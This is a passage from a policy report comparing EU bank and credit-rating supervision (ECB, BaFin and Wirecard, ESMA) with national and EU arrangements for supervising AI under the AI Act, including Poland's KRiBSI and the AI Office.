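To separate the ECB's effect from differences between large and small banks and from changes in the economy after 2014, Haselmann and colleagues compared how different banks rated the same borrower. They used German loan data from 2008 to 2017 on 43 banks that calculated risk weights with their own models, which supervisors have to approve. The ECB took over supervision of 29 of these banks, and the other 14 stayed with the German authorities. If a machinery maker had loans from one bank in each group and its business became riskier, both banks should have raised its risk weight. If only the bank under the ECB did so, the change of supervisor was the more likely reason.

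Haselmann and colleagues found that risk weights for the same firm rose by about 7 percentage points at banks that moved to ECB supervision, compared with banks that did not. The average risk weight at the large banks was about 47% before the move, so the increase implies roughly 15% more capital for a typical loan. The banks' relative losses on these loans did not change, which suggests that the increase was not due to lending on riskier terms.

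The ECB seems mainly to have ended an advantage that large banks had under German supervision. They had reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller bands did for the same firm, even though their loss rates on those loans were 0.6 points higher. This gap disappeared after the ECB took over their supervision. Banks with heavy losses had not received similar favours from the German authorities, so Haselmann and colleagues suspect that the authorities had become too close to the large banks, rather than that they were protecting weak banks to help the local economy.

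Something other than ECB supervision may have affected large banks at the same time. Haselmann and colleagues therefore compared banks of similar size and complexity whose supervisory teams had different proportions of German supervisors. Those with proportionally fewer German supervisors reported risk weights about 2 points higher. The researchers found no such difference between smaller banks above and below an artificial threshold of €15 billion. The ECB had also examined the large banks' loans before it took over. Dexia, by then winding down, failed that examination by €340 million, according to VRT NWS's *Dexia fails ECB stress test*. The examination could have raised risk weights by itself, but the German result held when Haselmann and colleagues excluded the period before the ECB took over. The exact size of the effect is still uncertain because the comparison group had 14 banks. Their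 less detailed data for the whole euro area point in the same direction.

Banks' risk models may have lost some information under the ECB's strict supervision. Haselmann and colleagues scored how well the models ranked borrowers by likelihood of default, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at the banks under German supervision, but fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the larger banks under the ECB. The fall was small, and the larger banks' models still ranked borrowers better, so the evidence for lost information is weaker than the evidence for strictness.

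Stricter supervision also moved some risk to smaller banks. The large banks cut their lending to the same firm by about 10% relative to the smaller banks, and by more if the firm was risky. Firms that had borrowed only from the large banks ended up with about 2.5% fewer employees than similar firms that had borrowed only from the smaller ones. Small banks are easier to wind up than large ones, so the shift may have made the financial system safer. But the smaller banks have less sophisticated risk management and, on this evidence, more lenient supervisors. The data don't show whether the ECB has prevented any bank failures.

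### Dependence on national staff

The ECB originally wanted national authorities to supply three quarters of the staff in its teams. It budgeted for 403 people of its own, which implied about 1,209 from the national authorities. In October 2013 the authorities reported 1,005. By June 2014 the figure had fallen to 834, partly because the first count had included inspectors and other specialists. In January 2015 it was 801. The ECB treated the 834 as a commitment, but some members of the Supervisory Board replied that they had only answered a survey.

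The European Court of Auditors found that the ECB could reject staff a national authority offered but could not require the authority to send more. In September 2015 the board's chair wrote to the authorities that the SSM had only about 60% of the staff per bank that American supervisors used for continuing supervision. National team members took instructions from the ECB coordinator, but their own authority decided on their careers, and only a third of the authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire used the ECB's feedback in staff appraisals.

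Inspections relied on national staff even more. Between January and October 2015, ECB staff led 29 of 235 inspections, or 12%. The teams had asked for 576 inspections that year and received approval for 250, partly because there were too few inspectors. After an inspection, a bank could wait up to 19 weeks for the final recommendations, by which time some findings might be out of date. The auditors could only partly judge the ECB's efficiency, because the ECB withheld documents it considered outside their mandate.

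Some of these problems have persisted. In 2023, 9 of 22 national supervisors still provided too few people for the joint teams, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). The auditors studied ten banks with many bad loans and found that the ECB had not consistently used its stronger powers when it found poor processes and data on bad loans. It had also set additional capital requirements for the riskiest banks at the bottom of the range its method allowed.

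The ECB (2023) defended its approach as the most efficient, citing a fall in bad loans, and mentioned 43 new permanent posts. Bad loans had fallen close to a record low, partly because of pressure from the ECB, but that does not explain why the riskiest banks should receive the lowest figure in their range. The ECB was stricter than national supervisors about risk weights, yet it could hesitate to use its powers after finding a problem.

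### When the local supervisor disagrees

Tröger (2013), in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism*, warned before the system started that it concentrated too much on disciplining national supervisors and too little on their incentives. Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, modelled this concern formally. In their model, a local supervisor decides how much effort to put into inspecting banks. More effort makes it more likely to discover a bank's true risk, but takes more resources. A tougher central supervisor then decides whether to intervene. It may be tougher because, for example, it cares more about damage abroad or less about upsetting an important local company. The local supervisor truthfully reports what it finds, but it can inspect less to avoid finding problems.

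Centralisation has two opposite effects on the local supervisor's effort. The supervisor has less reason to investigate banks because its findings may lead to an intervention it does not want. But a tougher standard also makes some banks give up on complying and instead take as much risk as they like. Even a lenient supervisor wants to catch those banks, so it has more reason to investigate.

An example with invented numbers shows how the balance can change. Suppose there are 100 banks, and nobody knows which are risky without inspecting them. The local supervisor gains 100 from correcting a very risky bank. It takes a net loss from correcting a moderately risky one, which is small if the local supervisor nearly agrees with the central supervisor and large if it does not. Finding out a bank's true risk with probability *p* costs 50*p*². If finding out is worth *V* on average, the local supervisor's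 net gain is *Vp* − 50*p*², which is largest when *p* = *V*/100.

| Who decides on intervention | Very risky banks | Moderately risky banks | Local loss from correcting a moderately risky bank | *V* | Chance of discovery | Very risky banks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local supervisor | 30 | 40 | None, because it leaves them alone | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Central supervisor, small disagreement | 40 | 30 | 10 | 40 − 3 = 37 | 37% | About 15 |
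| Central supervisor, large disagreement | 40 | 30 | 100 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 10% | 4 |

When the central and local supervisors disagree slightly, centralisation increases inspection. When they disagree strongly, the central supervisor applies a stricter standard but catches fewer than half as many very risky banks as the local supervisor did alone. If the local loss were above about 133, the local supervisor would not inspect at all. In the full model, banks also take more risk when inspection is weaker. Carletti and colleagues found the same two-sided result in the version they published in 2021.

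The ECB is less dependent than the central supervisor in the model, since it has its own staff in every team and receives data directly from banks. Carletti and colleagues mention two other safeguards: the ECB's right to take over smaller banks, and inspections of the largest banks by international teams under ECB leadership. The auditors' figures show that the ECB led few inspections in 2015, which suggests that the second safeguard was weak at first. The loss of information in the German data fits the model, but Haselmann and colleagues did not observe how hard anyone worked. The information may instead have been lost because the ECB asked banks for more cautious estimates, which can make good and bad borrowers look more alike.

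How much banks hide also depends on who supervises them. In Colliard's *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* (2017), local supervisors are more lenient because they ignore some of the damage that bank failures cause abroad, but banks hide less from them because of that leniency. A mix of local and central supervision can therefore be best, with more central control where failures would do more damage across borders.

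### Mixed teams for AI

The ECB has suggested that its system could be a model for other policy areas. The AI Office could create supervisory teams like the ECB's for the largest providers of GPAI models. The Office can investigate these providers itself, so it doesn't depend on national authorities as the ECB does, but its evaluation unit is small. A team for Mistral might combine Office engineers with a Polish official who tests the model in Polish and a Spanish official who knows how schools use it. The AI Act allows joint investigations but does not establish permanent teams.

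Carletti and colleagues' model suggests that a team's coordinator should not come from the provider's home country. A French official might hesitate to look for faults in Mistral, France's most prominent AI company. This matters less for American providers, which have no home member state in the same sense, although Ireland, for example, has reasons to keep companies with large offices in Dublin content.

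A national authority with three AI specialists may also refuse to lend one even if it fully agrees with the AI Office. In 2015 the ECB decided to reimburse the travel costs of national staff on inspections, but not their salaries. Five of the seven national authorities that answered the auditors' question wanted the ECB to pay salaries too. If the Office wanted mixed teams, it would do better to agree on staff numbers in writing at the start, pay for the staff it borrows, and have a say in their appraisals.

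The model applies more directly to chatbots and other AI systems that only the Office supervises. People harmed by such a system will often complain to a national authority, which then has to collect enough evidence for a formal request to the Office. If the Portuguese authority fears that a large fine would make the provider close its Lisbon office, it may not examine the complaints carefully. The Office would then receive no request and might conclude there was no problem in Portugal. The Office could reduce this risk by letting people complain to it directly and by comparing the number of complaints across countries.

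### Assets and computing power

The AI Act also uses a numerical threshold. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a GPAI model has capabilities high enough to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would reach this total in about 29 days.

The ECB's threshold of €30 billion determines who supervises a bank, while the rules stay largely the same. Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises GPAI models both above and below the threshold, but the rules differ. The duties below it are mostly about documentation and copyright, and the duties on systemic risk apply only above it.

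In banking, risky lending moved towards banks below the threshold, where supervision was more lenient. AI developers could similarly prefer to train models just below 10^25 operations. The AI Office would be better placed to notice this shift than the ECB was, because it also supervises the smaller models. But it would still need some regular information about those models, and their providers have fewer duties to supply it.

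Computing power is also a less stable measure than assets. A bank's assets appear in audited accounts every year, and a bank that grows past €30 billion moves to ECB supervision. The computing power used to train a model is an input rather than a measure of what the model can do. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations today could have an equally capable successor in two years that takes only 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a model below it based on other criteria, such as the model's abilities and number of users, much as the ECB can take over supervision of a small bank. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, which is roughly the argument that Landeskreditbank lost.

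The AI Act has no equivalent of the rule that the ECB supervises the three most significant banks in each country. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A small model that most Estonian hospitals relied on would have far fewer business users, but its failure could be very serious for Estonia. The Commission could still designate it on other grounds, but somebody would have to alert the Commission to it.

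### Measuring risk

The main limit of the comparison is that AI lacks the settled measures of risk that banking has. Bank supervisors worldwide calculate capital ratios in broadly the same way, and they eventually learn which borrowers failed to repay. Haselmann and colleagues could therefore check whether a supervisor had accepted overly optimistic figures. The ECB can also express its doubts about a bank as a number, such as 2% more capital. An AI supervisor can measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions in a particular test, but it has no agreed way to convert the result into the amount of protection the provider needs.

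Central supervision doesn't guarantee equal treatment without agreed measures. An opinion article in The Recursive describes two hypothetical banks that use the same AI model to detect money laundering. One ECB-led team worries most about dependence on the model's supplier, and another about testing and human oversight. Both teams may have good reasons, but the banks face different demands. The article proposes a common assessment matrix, which would make the teams ask the same questions but would not define how much risk is acceptable.

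ECMI, a research institute on capital markets, argues that centralising bank supervision was straightforward because it had one overriding aim, financial stability. The AI Act's aims are also harder to combine, since it is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation. For example, a hospital tool might treat patients more quickly but make more mistakes with older ones, and supervisors would have no single measure for weighing the two.

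Agreed measures can still mislead, as Dexia's capital ratio did. But Dexia had published the capital and risk-weighted assets behind the ratio, so outsiders could compare them with its total assets and see how much the ratio depended on the risk weights. If an AI provider concludes that a model's systemic risk is acceptable, outsiders have no comparable figures to check that conclusion.

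## One national supervisor or many: Wirecard and Poland's AI authority

Each EU country must decide whether one authority should supervise AI systems, or whether the existing supervisors of banks, medical devices and other fields should each supervise AI in their own. Poland created one new authority in 2026, while Ireland divided the work among 13 existing ones. European countries have faced the same choice in finance since the 1980s. Germany merged its financial supervisors in 2002, yet the payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 with €1.9 billion missing, and no supervisor had been responsible for the group as a whole.

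### Merging financial supervisors

Norway merged its banking and insurance supervisors in 1986, followed by Denmark in 1988 and Sweden in 1991. The three countries wanted to supervise groups that combined banks and insurers, and they had too few specialists to staff several agencies well. Taylor and Fleming (1999), in *Integrated Financial Supervision*, found that the merged agencies could offer better careers, which helped them recruit and keep staff. They could also send rare specialists where they were most needed, and they secured funding more easily than separate agencies had. This evidence is fairly soft because much of it is the agencies' own opinions.

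Finland made some of the same savings without a full merger. Its banking and securities supervisor shared the central bank's data collection and personnel services, while a separate agency supervised insurers.

In *Issues in the Unification of Financial Sector Supervision*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Abrams and Taylor (2000) considered economies of scale and better oversight of mixed groups the strongest arguments for merging supervisors. They warned that a badly managed merger could leave a country with less capacity to supervise, and concluded that the right choice depends on the country. Critics of single supervisors also argue that one agency may know too little about each industry and may have to balance conflicting aims, which makes it harder to judge whether it has done its job.

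When Norway assigned the same examiners to banks and insurers, the examiners became more consistent, but the loss of expertise outweighed this gain, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a study of Poland's plans by the Berlin research institute interface. Few people are good at both jobs. A bank examiner mostly judges whether borrowers will repay, while an insurance examiner may have to judge whether a company has set aside enough for claims that will arrive in 30 years.

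Keeping the specialists apart also has a drawback. Most of the Scandinavian agencies started by turning their predecessors into separate divisions, and Taylor and Fleming found that this did not significantly improve communication between the divisions. The agencies therefore made only limited progress in supervising mixed groups, although this had been a main reason for the mergers. Denmark and Sweden had also kept separate laws for each industry.

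Britain went further than the Scandinavian countries and later partly reversed course. From 2001 the FSA, which later dealt with Icesave, checked whether firms were sound and how they treated their customers. After the 2008 crisis, the government argued that no single body could concentrate properly on everything from the soundness of global banks to the sales practices of small financial advisers. In April 2013 it split the FSA's work by aim rather than by industry. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, now checks whether banks and insurers are sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees how firms treat customers and markets. Parliament also dropped the regulator's instruction to consider Britain's competitiveness, but restored competitiveness as a secondary objective in 2023.

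### How Wirecard avoided group supervision

Wirecard processed card payments for online shops and owned a small bank near Munich. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. From January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspected accounting fraud in Wirecard's Asian business. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that the company claimed to hold in trust accounts in the Philippines. Four days later the company admitted that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

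Germany's integrated supervisor, BaFin, covered banks, insurers and securities markets, but its responsibilities differed from one part of Wirecard to another.

| What needed supervision | Who was responsible before the collapse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wirecard Bank | BaFin, with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) | Covered only the bank |
| The parent company and the whole group | No banking supervisor | The parent counted as a technology company |
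| Published accounts | A private panel first, BaFin second | The panel was small and had no power to force companies to cooperate |
| Trading in Wirecard shares | BaFin | BaFin concentrated on investors who bet against Wirecard |
| Money laundering controls at the bank | BaFin | Covered only the bank |
| Money laundering controls at the parent | Unclear | BaFin and the district government of Lower Bavaria each thought it was not responsible |
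| EY's work as auditor | An oversight body under the economics ministry | Separate from BaFin |

Under EU banking law, a parent company is a financial holding company if its subsidiaries are mainly banks or other financial firms. Supervisors then examine the whole group as well as the bank. BaFin and the Bundesbank concluded in 2017 that Wirecard's parent did not meet this definition, and they had not changed their conclusion when the company collapsed. The fraud may have contributed to that conclusion, because Wirecard had booked the invented business outside the bank, which made banking look like a smaller part of the group.

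Group supervision might not have exposed the fraud, because banking supervisors also rely on audited accounts and EY had approved Wirecard's for years. But the supervisors would have had a reason to ask why a company reporting so much cash in Asia kept borrowing.

A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, checked listed companies' accounts under a contract with the government. BaFin could take over if a company refused to cooperate or if BaFin seriously doubted the panel's work. In February 2019 BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. The panel had about 15 employees and had not finished when Wirecard collapsed 16 months later.

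BaFin's securities supervisors suspected Wirecard's critics of manipulating the market. In February 2019 BaFin banned new bets against the company's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against journalists and traders. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, had supported the ban in a formal opinion, so it shared the misjudgement.

### ESMA's review and Germany's reforms

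ESMA published a fast peer review of the case on 3 November 2020. It covered only how BaFin and the panel had supervised Wirecard's financial reporting, so it did not assess the supervision of the bank or of money laundering controls.

The reviewers found that BaFin and the panel should have selected Wirecard's accounts for examination earlier. When the panel did examine them, it did not properly address the allegations from journalists and whistleblowers. The two bodies also disagreed about each other's role, and strict confidentiality rules may have kept them from sharing what they knew. The reviewers also saw a heightened risk of political influence, because BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before it acted. BaFin knew too little about which shares its own employees held.

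In early 2021 the government announced that BaFin's president would leave, and later that year parliament abolished the two-stage system. Since January 2022 BaFin alone has examined listed companies' accounts. It can search premises, question people and tell the public that it is investigating a company. The reform also restricted share trading by BaFin's staff and made companies change their auditor at least every ten years. In 2024 the EU amended its definition of a financial holding company, which should bring more groups led by technology companies under group supervision.

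Germany kept its single supervisor and gave it more responsibility. That seems right, since three separate agencies would have faced the same definition of a financial holding company, with more boundaries between them. But merging agencies does not by itself determine who should examine a company that fits two descriptions.

### How Poland's AI authority lost its own office

In 2025 Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs proposed a new Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, known by its Polish abbreviation KRiBSI. Its impact assessment, *Ocena skutków regulacji* (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2025), made much the same argument as the Scandinavian countries. The assessment said that Poland had few AI specialists and that several authorities would compete for them. It also said that no existing authority had all the expertise the AI Act requires, so one new authority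 would cost less than training staff at many.

Under the original plan, KRiBSI would decide cases, and an independent Bureau with 100 staff by 2027 would carry out inspections and other enforcement. According to interface, the ministry estimated the cost at 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years.

The finance ministry objected that the AI Act did not require a new agency. It first suggested a unit linked to the digital ministry and later proposed placing KRiBSI inside the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry then submitted two versions of the bill, one with the Bureau and one without. In February 2026 a government committee approved the version without it. A unit inside the digital ministry would do the daily work, with 70 experts by 2027, at a cost of about 278 million złoty (€65 million) over ten years.

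Parliament kept this arrangement in the final law, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026). Its yearly spending limits for 2026 to 2035 total about 248 million złoty (€58 million), 45% less than the original plan. The further fall since February is probably due in part to KRiBSI's late start, as the limit for 2026 is only 9.3 million złoty.

The smaller budget may be enough. As interface points out, Spain's AI supervisory agency had about 30 staff in mid-2025. But it shares the work with six other Spanish bodies, while the Polish unit has to serve an authority that covers nearly every field.

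### Independence inside a ministry

The law protects KRiBSI's decisions fairly well. Parliament appoints the chair for five years and can dismiss the chair early only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction. Ministry employees who work for KRiBSI must be independent in that work, and only KRiBSI's members can decide whether a company has broken the law.

KRiBSI's staffing, spending and leadership are less protected than its decisions. The ministry employs the staff. An earlier draft gave the chair control over personnel in the unit, but according to interface, the February draft returned it to the ministry's director general. Under the final law, the chair still only cooperates with this official. The digital minister monitors KRiBSI's spending and, if the chair leaves early, chooses which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor. Króliński (2026) points out in *The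 AI Act's enforcement gap* that the ministry therefore administers an authority that is supposed to oversee the ministry's own policy field independently.

ESMA worried about the finance ministry's influence on BaFin even though BaFin was a separate institution with its own staff. KRiBSI has less protection from ministerial influence. A minister could weaken it by leaving ten posts empty, which would have a similar effect to interfering in a particular case and attract less attention.

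The first chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, also came from the digital ministry, where, as a director, she had been responsible for PLLuM, Poland's national language model. The impact assessment had named her as the contact for the bill. Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* that she was the only candidate a few days before the application deadline. The lower house of parliament appointed her on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026).

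This background may well help her build an authority from nothing, and few people in Poland know both AI and the new law as well as she does. But if a public office used a chatbot based on PLLuM and somebody complained, ministry employees would have to inspect their own ministry's product, under a chair who had helped create it. The law has rules on conflicts of interest, but KRiBSI could avoid the problem more reliably by using outside experts for such complaints.

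KRiBSI's aims could also conflict, as the FSA's did. The law requires it both to enforce the AI Act and to support innovation and the competitiveness of Polish AI. Before her appointment, Krzypkowska said that one priority was regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision. Her first planned inspections concern systems that rate employees' emotions and apps that "undress" people in photographs, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). The AI Act prohibits most such uses, so KRiBSI will rarely have to choose between safety and innovation in these cases. The choice would be harder if a popular Polish recruitment tool had doubtful test results.

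People were already sending complaints in late September (Rzeczpospolita, *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI*, 2026), about a month before the rules on inspections and infringement cases took effect. By early November, KRiBSI had held its first meeting and opened its online services.

### Whether Poland really has a single authority

The law names only KRiBSI as the market surveillance authority for AI systems. But it requires KRiBSI to "cooperate" with the financial supervisor on matters under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, which leaves financial AI to financial supervisors unless a country chooses another authority. Naming KRiBSI could count as choosing another authority, but "cooperate" could equally mean that the financial supervisor keeps the job. The law does at least require the two bodies to exchange information, some of it confidential.

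The government's explanatory memorandum, Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, suggests that the single authority is partly temporary. It says the bill does not cover high-risk systems, which sectoral bodies will later help supervise in fields such as medicine, transport and border control. Poland may therefore end up with an arrangement closer to those of the other countries, with KRiBSI at the centre.

For now, KRiBSI brings in sector knowledge through its members. The competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms authorities choose four of the seven, who could outvote the chair and two deputies, so KRiBSI is less centralised than it looks. But no health or employment authority has a seat, although hospitals and employers use some of the most sensitive high-risk systems. KRiBSI can invite experts from these fields, but they cannot vote.

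### Ireland and Germany

Ireland chose almost the opposite design. In September 2025 it designated 13 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and announced a new national AI office, due by August 2026. The office will coordinate the 13 authorities, represent Ireland in dealings with the EU and run a regulatory sandbox. It will also share technical expertise with the authorities, much as Finland's central bank shared its services with a supervisor, so that the health authority, for example, can keep its knowledge of hospitals without hiring its own machine learning engineers. But the office will have no market surveillance powers, so if a sectoral authority ignores a problem, the office can only try to persuade it to act.

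Germany's plan lies between the Polish and Irish ones. It has two market surveillance authorities, by interface's count. BaFin would supervise AI connected with financial services, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, would supervise most other AI. The count excludes the product authorities, which would supervise AI in the products they already check. The Network Agency would also house a centre to advise the other authorities.

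Dividing the work also takes time. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* mentions reports that disputes over who would get which powers delayed France's designations for months. Meyers (2024), in *Implementing the AI Act*, predicted "turf wars" over uses of AI that span several industries, and recommended either central enforcement or a quick way to resolve inconsistent decisions. At Wirecard's parent company, by contrast, two authorities each thought the other should check the company's money laundering controls. Such disputes are more dangerous because outsiders may not notice them.

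### Who decides what a system is

Two public authorities, BaFin and the Bundesbank, classified Wirecard's parent as a technology company. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider classifies its own system first, so the classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the system's purpose. A description such as "office assistant" may be accurate when the system is sold but misleading a year later.

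Poland lets companies settle such questions in advance. For 150 złoty (about €35), a company can ask KRiBSI how the AI Act applies to its product. The answer binds KRiBSI and the other Polish authorities it can consult, but not authorities abroad. KRiBSI has 30 days to reply, or 60 in very complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation counts as the official opinion. KRiBSI can correct a mistake later, but a company must not suffer for having relied on the opinion in the meantime. The deadline helps small firms that need an answer before launching a product. But with a staff of 70 at most, KRiBSI could approve a wrong classification by falling behind. A safer rule would be to refund the fee and leave the question open.

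The national designs differ most clearly when many industries use the same assistant. Suppose a software firm builds an office assistant on another company's model, so that national authorities supervise it. A hospital then uses it to decide which patients to see first, a bank to assess loan applications, and an employer to rank job applicants. Like the hotel chain that sorted job applications with Mistral's chatbot, each customer may now count as the provider of a high-risk system. In a country with sectoral supervisors, three different authorities supervise these three systems, and a fourth may supervise the original assistant.

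Now suppose an update makes the assistant rate older people lower. Each of the three sectoral authorities receives four complaints and normally opens an investigation after ten (these numbers are invented). None of them investigates, although a single authority with all 12 complaints would. Ireland's AI office could solve this problem if the 13 authorities sent it their complaints in a common format. Germany's advisory centre could do the same, but only if BaFin and the product authorities took part.

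A single authority would notice the pattern sooner but might not know what it meant. Age can be a legitimate factor when a hospital estimates how quickly a patient's condition might worsen, but an employer seldom has a good reason to consider it. Judging the two systems therefore requires knowledge of emergency medicine and recruitment respectively, and Norway's experience suggests that one examiner should not do both. A joint team could do the technical analysis of the update together and have a specialist judge each use.

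Someone still has to convene such a team. The simplest solution would be to make one general authority responsible for every AI system until a sectoral authority accepts the case in writing. The general authority should also review the classification when a system's main use changes. Wirecard kept its 2017 classification for three years, during which it became one of Germany's largest listed companies.

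## Direct EU supervision of a few global firms: credit rating agencies and AI model providers

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has been the EU's only supervisor of credit rating agencies since July 2011. This is probably the closest financial precedent for the AI Office's work on general-purpose AI models, because in both cases one European body deals directly with a small number of mostly American companies. ESMA has enforced rules on conflicts of interest and transparency, but its largest fine on an agency was about €5 million, and three agencies still dominate the market. The AI Office can impose much larger fines, but in its first four months of enforcement it has mainly requested information. It also lacks ESMA's legal independence and fee income.

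### Why one authority supervises rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, usually given as a grade, with AAA the highest. The large agencies earn most of their rating income from the borrowers they rate, so an agency may win more business by rating generously. Before 2008 they gave top grades to many securities built from American mortgages that later defaulted. European banks had bought such securities partly because the rules let them hold less capital against highly rated assets.

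At the time, European authorities relied mainly on a voluntary code for the agencies. The EU adopted a binding regulation in 2009 but left national authorities to register and supervise the agencies. An agency in Paris could rate a Spanish company's bond for an investor in Finland, so much of the French officials' work would have benefited people abroad. The de Larosière report had already recommended a European supervisor for the agencies. Once ESMA existed, the legislators amended the regulation to make it that supervisor.

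National governments gave up supervision of credit rating agencies more easily than they later gave up supervision of banks. Few agencies were involved, and no finance ministry would have to rescue one that failed. GPAI providers resemble rating agencies in both respects, which may help explain why member states accepted central supervision of models but kept supervision of most AI systems.

### Registration, fees and investigations

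Banks and insurers in the EU can use an agency's ratings to calculate their capital only if ESMA has registered the agency or accepted its ratings through a special procedure for foreign agencies. ESMA has 20 working days to check that an application is complete and normally another 45 to decide. A registered agency pays an annual fee based on its turnover, so the industry finances most of this supervision.

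ESMA's staff collect regular data from the agencies, question analysts and inspect offices. If they find signs of a serious breach, ESMA appoints an investigating officer who has not been involved in supervising that agency. The officer hears the company and sends the file to ESMA's Board of Supervisors, which decides on a fine. The company can appeal to a board that the three European Supervisory Authorities share, and then to the EU courts. As in the Danske Bank case, the heads of national authorities vote on the decision, but here they are judging a company rather than another national authority.

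Appeals against ESMA's fines can succeed. In 2018 ESMA fined five Nordic banks €495,000 each for including what amounted to credit ratings in their research for investors without registering as rating agencies. The following year the appeal board agreed that the banks had broken the rules but found that they had not been negligent, so the banks did not have to pay.

The regulation forbids ESMA from interfering with the content of ratings or with the agencies' methods. If Moody's gives Italy a low rating, ESMA may check whether Moody's followed its own published method, but it can't ask for a higher rating. Without this rule, governments could try to use the supervisor to improve their ratings. ESMA's separation from the Commission is useful for the same reason, since the agencies also rate the EU's bonds.

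The AI Office has to go further than ESMA and judge whether a provider's measures against systemic risk are good enough, as well as whether the provider followed its own procedure. It also lacks the record of outcomes that ESMA and bank supervisors can draw on. ESMA publishes statistics on how often borrowers with each credit rating defaulted.

### Small fines and a concentrated market

The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2015 that ESMA had established its supervision of rating agencies well but that the supervision was not yet fully effective. Critics have concentrated on the penalties. These are some of the fines that ESMA has imposed on registered agencies:

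| Agency | Year | Fine | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRS | 2015 | €30,000 | Weak internal controls and records |
| Fitch | 2016 | €1.38 million | Passing on confidential information about coming country ratings, among other breaches |
| Moody's | 2017 | €1.24 million | Explaining too little about its ratings of international bodies |
| Fitch | 2019 | €5.13 million | Conflicts of interest involving a large shareholder |
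| Moody's | 2021 | €3.70 million | Conflicts of interest involving shareholders |
| S&P | 2023 | €1.11 million | Releasing ratings too early |
| Scope | 2024 | €2.20 million | Conflicts of interest |

The 2023 fine was roughly 0.01% of the annual revenue of S&P's parent company, which was about $11 billion in 2022. In September 2024 the American securities regulator fined S&P and Moody's $20 million each for failing to preserve employees' electronic messages.

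ESMA could not have imposed a fine of that size for a similar breach. The regulation gives each type of breach a basic amount of at most €750,000, which ESMA multiplies by set factors if there are aggravating circumstances. Suppose a breach with the highest basic amount lasted more than six months (a factor of 1.5) and revealed systemic weaknesses in the agency (2.2). ESMA adds the increase from each factor to the basic amount:

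€750,000 + €375,000 + €900,000 = €2,025,000

Fines are also capped at 20% of the agency's annual turnover. For an agency with a turnover of €500 million, the cap would be €100 million, about 50 times the fine in the example, so it limits fines only on small agencies. A large agency could pay much more than the normal amounts only if it had profited from the breach, because the fine must at least equal the profit.

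ESMA's strongest sanction is to withdraw an agency's registration. This threat is credible against a small agency but less so against S&P, because banks across the EU would suddenly need other ratings for thousands of borrowers. The AI Office may have the same difficulty withdrawing a model that hospitals and public offices use every day. It can at least use heavy fines or a partial restriction first, such as limiting access to one dangerous ability.

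S&P, Moody's and Fitch still earn more than 90% of rating revenue in the EU, by ESMA's calculations. Since 2013 a borrower that wants two or more ratings has had to consider hiring an agency with a market share of 10% or less, but it may choose only large ones if it records that decision. Investors prefer names they know, and the European Central Bank accepted ratings from only four agencies for its own lending until it added the German agency Scope in 2023. ESMA controls neither investors' preferences nor the central bank's choice of agencies, so the concentration is weak evidence about the quality of its supervision. But it does suggest that the EU shouldn't expect the AI Office to create competition among model developers. Strict rules may even favour the largest companies, since a small developer has to spread the cost of compliance over fewer customers.

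Supervision has clearly changed how credit rating agencies document their methods and separate their analysts from their owners' interests. It is harder to tell whether the ratings have become more accurate, because the economy and the agencies' methods changed at the same time.

### What an EU agency may decide

The detailed scale of fines also has a legal background. The EU treaties give powers to institutions such as the Commission but say little about what agencies may decide. The Court of Justice filled part of this gap in *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won.

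The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to another body if the courts can review how that body uses them. The institution may not delegate discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy, because that would move responsibility to a body to which the treaties did not assign it. Lawyers call this limit the Meroni doctrine.

For ESMA, the most important later case is C-270/12. In 2012 the legislators allowed ESMA to ban or restrict short selling in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then a member state, argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion because it would have to make difficult economic judgements. The Court of Justice disagreed in January 2014. ESMA could act only if a cross-border problem threatened the financial system or the orderly functioning of markets and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult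 others first and review each measure at least every three months. The judgment showed that an agency may make hard decisions with large effects if the law sets narrow enough conditions.

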